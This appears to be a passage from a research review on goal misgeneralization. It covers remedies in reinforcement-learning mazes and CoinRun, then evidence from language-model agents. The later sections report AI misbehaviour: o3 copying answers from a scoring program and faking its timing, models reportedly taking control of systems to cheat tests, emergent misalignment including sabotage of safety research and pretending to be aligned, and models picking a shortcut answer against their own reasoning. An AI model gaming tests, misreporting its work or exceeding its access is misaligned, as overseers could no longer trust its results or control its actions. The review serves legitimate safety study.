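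They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum earns within ε of the best possible average reward on any mix of levels. The adversary looks for high regret instead of low reward because an adversary that only minimized reward could choose impossible levels, which would teach the agent nothing.

In practice, the adversary keeps a store of levels and alternates between two steps:

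1. Draw new levels from the ordinary mix, estimate the agent's regret on each and keep the levels with the highest estimates.
2. Train the agent on levels from the store and update the estimates.

A more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the results if their regret is high.

In one task, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. With either adversary, the mouse learned to seek the cheese rather than the corner when the cheese was elsewhere in just 1% of levels, compared with about 10% for ordinary training. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the alternative, down to one level in 100,000.

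Exact regret can rarely be calculated, because that requires knowing the best possible reward in each level. The researchers could calculate it for their small mazes by solving them. They also tested a more realistic estimate, which is the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a level minus what it earns there now. If a wall-seeking agent has never touched the coin in some level, both numbers are 0, so the estimated regret is 0 even though the true regret is 1. In the task with keys and chests, where agents rarely did well by chance in the levels that mattered, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

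If no training level separates the goals, an adversary that can only replay levels cannot find one that does. ACCEL could still prevent goal misgeneralization when its edits could create such levels. Moving only the cheese is an intervention in the causal sense, but ACCEL found useful edits by trial and error, and the agent had no explicit causal representation.

### Keeping several hypotheses about the reward

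A learner can also keep the rival goals separate instead of settling on one. ACE, the proprietary algorithm of Armstrong and colleagues, did this in CoinRun. They also describe a related public method, DivDis, which trains a network with several outputs that must all fit the labelled data. On unlabelled data from the new situation, DivDis penalizes the mutual information between the outputs, meaning how much one output reveals about another.

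Suppose both outputs predict reward when the agent stands at a coin beside the wall. The unlabelled pictures come from levels with moved coins, and the agent is at the wall in half of them. If both outputs follow the wall, either one fully determines the other, and they share one bit of information. If one follows the coin and the other follows the wall, they share much less information, so the penalty falls. The method needs pictures in which the coin is away from the wall, but nobody has to label which one earns the reward.

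A person still has to choose the hypothesis, as one did for ACE. After another 100,000 steps of training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent could turn back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck against the right wall. But it missed more than a quarter of the coins, so the correct hypothesis did not guarantee competent behaviour.

A person can choose from a long list of goals by giving relatively few answers. With 65,536 rival goals, 16 yes-or-no answers would be enough if each ruled out half of those remaining. Getting the intended goal onto the list is harder. A network with two outputs cannot keep four rival goals separate, and the person's answers cannot recover a goal that the network never represented.

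### Feedback from a language model

A language model can list unintended goals that an agent might learn. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried this on the maze with cheese in the upper right corner. They trained an agent for two thirds of the usual time, then gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 of the agent's runs and asked how the training might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified the cheese and its location as indistinguishable.

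Next, they put the agent in mazes with cheese in random places and recorded 158 runs. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these runs, and they trained a reward model on its answers. GPT-4 chose the second run in 56% of pairs and the first in 43%, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. For the last third of training, they returned the agent to its original mazes and replaced the game's reward with the reward model.

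They varied the size of the region where cheese could appear during training. When the cheese was then placed fully at random, the method improved results for seven region sizes and matched ordinary training for the other three. It didn't help at size 1, where the cheese was always in the same place during training. The reward model may have learned to reward reaching cheese rather than corners, but the agent was training in mazes where reaching either earned the same score. They seem to have compared one agent of each kind per setting, so some of the gains could be due to chance.

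GPT-4 was better at judging maze paths than at finding them. It correctly said whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of cases, where guessing would give 50%, but it solved only 10% of mazes and none that required more than three moves. Nait El Barj and Sautory take this as a hopeful sign for supervising agents at tasks the supervisor cannot do.

However, the prompts stated that the mouse should get to the cheese, so GPT-4 did not have to work out whether the intended goal was the cheese or the corner. The cheese's location was also only one of eight possible problems in the published analysis, along with moving walls, larger mazes and fake cheese, and people chose which one to work on.

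### Noticing a change and asking for help

The remedies so far try to correct the goal before deployment. But in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that training cannot cover everything an agent will meet. For example, a robot may learn to make coffee on a clear counter and later find a vase there. It cannot tell from its training data whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Plaut proposes that the agent recognize such situations and ask a person, or take a safe action until help arrives.

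The agent has to know when to ask. Trinh and colleagues found that their CoinRun agent mostly asked after it had run past the coin. Plaut describes a 2026 follow-up in which a request hands control to an expert for the rest of the level. It compared several rules:

- **A simple heuristic** asks with the same small probability at every step.
- **MaxProb** asks when even the agent's most likely action has a low probability.
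- **Learned detectors** look for unusual situations, for instance with an ensemble or with SVDD, which scores how much an observation differs from those in training.
- **The random baseline** decides at the start of each level whether to ask.

The heuristic and MaxProb did best, while the ensemble and SVDD did not beat the random baseline. Plaut suspects the detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than such methods usually have to detect.

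The heuristic works because an agent with the wrong goal takes longer. If an agent asks with a probability of 0.5% per step, it asks in 22% of the levels it finishes in 50 steps. An agent still jumping against the right wall after 500 steps has asked in 92% of levels. Plaut acknowledges that this works only because going to the wall is harmless. If touching the wall killed the agent, the heuristic would usually react too late. Even the best rules had only moderate success.

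In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this problem that includes several kinds of environment. The agent never interacts with the expert during training, so it can't learn from practice when to ask for help.

Plaut and colleagues have also proved that asking a mentor for help can work in principle. Under their assumptions, an agent's average performance approaches its mentor's while the rate of questions falls to zero, even if some mistakes are irreparable. They assume that the agent can measure exactly how similar a new situation is to familiar ones, and that what it knows carries over between similar situations. The choice of similarity measure matters because a CoinRun level with a moved coin is almost identical, pixel by pixel, to an ordinary level but calls for different behaviour.

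A second theorem covers agents that have no mentor but can always take a safe default action. It assumes that the reward for acting does not drop suddenly as situations become less familiar. This assumption may not hold for an agent that has learned a proxy goal. For example, moving the coin one column away from the wall reduces a wall-seeking agent's reward from 1 to 0.

One objection is that an agent with the wrong goal might avoid asking. Plaut agrees that it probably would if it were acting strategically, and intends the method for training, not for catching a misaligned agent afterwards. The agent should be uncertain about its goal from the beginning, so that it has a reason to ask.

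### Where the missing information comes from

All these remedies have to supply something that the original training data lacked:

| Remedy | What separates the rival goals | Who supplies it | If no training case separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | rewards in levels where the goals conflict | the designers' reward function | fails, unless edits create such levels |
| Several reward hypotheses | unlabelled levels where the goals conflict, and a choice | the new environment and a person | works only if new levels separate them |
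| Language-model feedback | comparisons of runs where the goals conflict | a language model that knows the intended goal | showed no gain in the maze experiment |
| Asking for help | an expert's actions after the shift | the expert | can work if the agent asks in time |
| Causal world model | a prediction of where the goals would conflict | the model, but a person must still choose | can list rival goals but not choose one |

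A causal model therefore can't replace the reward function, the person or the expert as a source of information about which goal is right. It would help by reducing the effort needed to get that information from them.

A causal model could help in choosing training levels. If a level has 100 movable parts and moving only one of them distinguishes the goals, random edits need 100 tries on average to find it. An agent or designer with the right causal model could make that edit first. Skipping the search matters little in a fast simulator, where ACCEL can try thousands of edits, but could matter a lot for a robot that practises in a real kitchen.

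Detection might also improve, because a detector that received the positions of the coin and the wall as separate numbers could flag that the distance between them had always been 0 and was now 5. But new situations differ from old ones in many harmless ways. With 20 variables there are 190 pairs, and if each pair independently looked unusual in 1% of ordinary levels, 85% of ordinary levels would raise an alarm. The detector would also need a way to identify which relations bear on the goal, such as the one between the coin and the wall.

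A language model can also list rival goals without being given an explicit causal model. GPT-4 identified the confusion between cheese and corner from a description of the maze and some recorded runs. An explicit causal model would be more useful where nobody can describe the environment well in words, or where the list must be complete enough to test systematically.

None of these experiments compared a remedy with and without a causal representation, so the benefit remains hypothetical. The closest evidence comes from Trinh and colleagues, whose agent apparently had no internal features for the coin. A representation that included the coin would probably have helped the agent ask for help in time. But a separate network learned to detect the coin from ordinary pixels after training on levels where detecting it helped.

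## Language-model agents: causal knowledge and learned goals

Large language models acquire a lot of causal knowledge in pretraining, including that the moon causes tides and that wet streets don't cause rain. Developers then train them with reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing code. If knowledge of causes and of people's wishes were enough to make an agent pursue the intended goal, these agents should do so.

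Language-model agents are an imperfect test of whether causal representations prevent goal misgeneralization, because their training rewards are often wrong. An agent that cheats may have learned exactly the behavior that was rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes such cases from goal misgeneralization, although the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralization among the concepts closely related to reward hacking.

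### Whether models trained on text stay confused about causes

One argument holds that making language models larger won't fix causal confusion. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that others wrote, so training rewards learning any correlation that improves its predictions, causal or not. Suppose a model is trained on records of when people wear shorts and buy ice cream, but the records leave out the weather. People in shorts buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of other days. If 80% of the days in the records are sunny, the model learns that people in shorts buy ice cream 77% of the time. If 20% are sunny, it learns 38%. More records from the same places won't correct the estimate for a place with different weather, and neither figure shows how often people would buy ice cream if they were given shorts to wear.

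The forum post *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* restates the problem in terms of interventions: an agent needs P(X | do(A)) for its actions A, but it learns P(X | Y) from static text. If the agent confuses the two and the confusion concerns its goal, the result could be goal misgeneralization.

One reply is that text also describes interventions, such as experiments, recipes and bug fixes. People also learn much of what they know about causes by reading. Few have run a trial on smoking, for example. Another reply is that fine-tuning by interaction will correct any remaining errors. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) partly supports this, arguing that acting on the world can separate causes from correlates but that rewarding correct outcomes does not. Fine-tuning can even introduce such errors. In *Attuned to Change*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe how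 pretrained models can come to rely on spurious features when the fine-tuning data are confounded.

Later evidence supports both sides. In *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), a language model learned the direction of causation from interventional data alone, getting it right in 41 of 50 cases. When observational correlations competed with that evidence, the model got 18 right and reversed 19. Removing the observational evidence from the context immediately restored the ability. So the model had learned about causes but did not always use that knowledge.

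Causal confusion has not kept language-model agents from acting competently. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes OpenAI models that took control of an internal software system during training and later attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. An agent could hardly do this without predicting the effects of its actions well. But these models had also learned by interaction, so their behavior isn't evidence of what text alone would have taught them. The part of the argument about goals is harder to dismiss.

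### Models that could say what the user wanted

The clearest examples come from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report on models' behaviour in software and AI research tasks by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program, and a scoring program would compare its output with the correct answer. The program o3 wrote found the answer in the scoring program, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

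Such cheating was rare on one large set of tasks, at 0.7% of runs. It was more than 43 times as common on a second set, where o3 could read the whole scoring function. On a task from the second set, METR also tried adding instructions to the prompt, with 20 runs for each version. Rogero reprints the results:

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
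| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the result will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

A difference of 10 percentage points is only two runs, so none of the instructions clearly helped. On some other tasks, o3 reliably thought that its behavior matched the user's intention, and METR thinks models may treat certain tasks as games where tricks are allowed. That explanation fits poorly with the ten "no" answers, though o3 gave them after making the plan.

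This is only indirect evidence about goal misgeneralization. o3 earned no reward in METR's tests, and METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating earned reward, so the training reward was probably flawed. Still, the case is a good counterexample to the idea that an agent that knows the intended goal will pursue it.

Rogero also describes a more controlled experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what users and developers prefer and what the grading program rewards, then tested it where these conflicted. o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewards, and did so more as training went on. This resembles the case of the robot whose reward depended on the camera picture and not on the coin.

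### How an explanation changes what a model learns

Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with exploitable flaws. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. Researchers call such broad misbehaviour from narrow training emergent misalignment. According to Rogero, later training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

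One simple remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model in its training prompts that cheating is acceptable, then leave that statement out after training. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which this reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%. The model still learns to cheat, but it generalizes less from the cheating.

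A simple probability example suggests why this might work. Suppose 10% of students are dishonest. A dishonest student cheats on a test 80% of the time and an honest one 2% of the time. If you see a student cheat, the probability that the student is dishonest rises from 10% to 82%. But if the teacher had asked everyone to cheat, and both kinds of student obeyed 80% of the time, seeing a student cheat would leave that probability at 10%. The prompt may similarly explain the cheating without implying a generally bad character, although training a network is not literally this calculation.

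In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether such an explanation has to be in the prompt. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs. Models that learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt averaged between 0.25 and 0.36 across ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Inoculated models also cheated, but they scored close to models that never learned to cheat.

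Next, they tried to make the model believe the same explanation. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training environments. The model came to endorse this view, even in debates and when judging its own cheating. After learning to cheat, however, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than in every run without the documents. Inoculation prompts still worked on these models, though one prompt was unreliable.

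The documents could steer generalization when they created a new association. In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents linked reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, the view that an act's outcomes determine whether it is right. Models trained on them gave more consequentialist answers after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association more easily than they can override one from pretraining. The experiment used one model and one training environment. Jose and Stastny also mention that another group found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts.

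This result is encouraging for the causal proposal because the explanation in the prompt changed what the model learned from similar behaviour, so a model's account of its reward seems to matter. But a model can also state and defend an account that does not guide what it learns. This is worrying because it means designers can't verify an agent's goal by asking it why it received a reward.

### Adapters that absorb the unwanted behaviour

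Riché and colleagues replace the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a network's behaviour:

1. Train an adapter on examples of only the unwanted behaviour.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the real task, whose data contain both wanted and unwanted behaviour.
3. Remove the first adapter and deploy the second.

Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted behaviour, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. In one test, the training data consisted of dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French. The model was meant to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly harmful. The basic adapter reduced harmfulness more than an inoculation prompt did, and the model spoke French about as well with either method.

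Adapters also work where a prompt can't produce the behaviour. In another test, the training answers were French text in a cipher that the model could not write on request. With ordinary training, the quality of the decoded French was close to 0 after 5,000 examples and above 0.20 after 50,000. With adapters, models learned to respond in French without reliably learning the cipher. An inoculation prompt did not stop models from learning the cipher.

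Two controls suggest that the adapter works because of what it contains. A random adapter of the same size did no better than ordinary training, and an adapter for an unrelated behaviour helped much less than the right one. After training with inoculation prompts, a later prompt saying the model is *not* malicious can bring the bad behaviour back. The basic adapter created no new triggers of this kind in three set-ups. However, it kept less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompts did, and the confidence intervals over all nine set-ups are too wide to show how much better adapters are.

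This evidence is also indirect, because the training data demonstrated the unwanted behaviour. The method may also transfer poorly to a case like CoinRun. French and dangerous advice are separate parts of an answer, so a model that already gives dangerous advice can still improve its French. In CoinRun, however, an adapter that already ran to the wall would earn the full reward in every ordinary level, so the second adapter could gain no more reward by learning about the coin. Designers would also have to know in advance that reaching the wall was the unwanted goal the first adapter should absorb.

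### Tests with a correct reward

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran an experiment much closer to CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They trained language models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. The reward was always accurate, but a model could earn the same reward by solving each problem or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answer in random positions.

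The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some models still worked out the right answer before choosing the wrong option. Mishra and colleagues counted these cases in two ways, by comparing the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer and by asking another language model to judge the reasoning. These are the shares of all test problems after training with the answer always at A:

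| Model | Number check | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.6% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 15.6% | 29.1% |

When the same models were trained with shuffled answers, the number check gave at most 0.5% and the judge at most 11.4%. The two methods give different effect sizes, especially for Qwen2.5-3B, but both show a clear increase in the three models that used the shortcut.

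This is the most direct evidence that a language model can work out what the intended goal requires and still do something else. But the training made it easier for the models' answers to depart from their reasoning. The models first learned to answer with a letter alone, then to give the letter before their reasoning, and finally to reason before answering. The reward never depended on the reasoning. An agent that must reason before it can choose each action might be less likely to ignore its conclusions.

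The preference for option A also appeared outside mathematics. On a question about a moral choice, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers removed the preference in some models, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions from other subjects. This is consistent with the persistence of earlier goals in Brown and Young's mazes.

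In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a generalization failure to study how training selects between behaviours. They taught a small model to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Alice answered questions with the label A correctly and refused those with the label B, while Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions with label A raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%. When the same questions had label B, accuracy fell from 40% to 0%, because the model now almost always answered as Alice, although it could still answer the questions.

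They also analysed what happens when several behaviours earn the same reward. Let wᵢ be the probability of behaviour i, r\* the highest reward that any behaviour earns on average, and R̄ the current average reward. In their simplified model, any two behaviours i and j that both earn r\* satisfy

rate of change of log(wᵢ / wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r\* − R̄)

If behaviour i starts out more likely, the right side is positive until training reaches the best possible reward, so behaviour i's lead grows. Suppose a pretrained agent is initially more likely to seek the coin than the wall. Training in ordinary CoinRun levels would then strengthen that preference, even though the reward fits both goals. Pretraining could plausibly help in this way, but the effect depends on the agent's initial inclinations as well as its knowledge. The analysis also treats the behaviours as fixed, whereas real training can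 change them.

None of these experiments varies the causal quality of a model's representation while keeping the reward data the same. Mishra and colleagues' comparison of model sizes comes closest, since the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly resisted the shortcut. But larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways, and Llama 3.1-8B did not resist the shortcut, although it was larger than some models that did.

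A direct test could start with two copies of one model. Researchers would teach only one copy that moving an answer to another letter doesn't change whether it is correct, and check that this copy predicts the effects of such moves better than the other does. They would then train both copies on problems where the correct answer is always A. If both chose A equally often once the answers were shuffled, the better causal knowledge would have made no difference to the learned goal.
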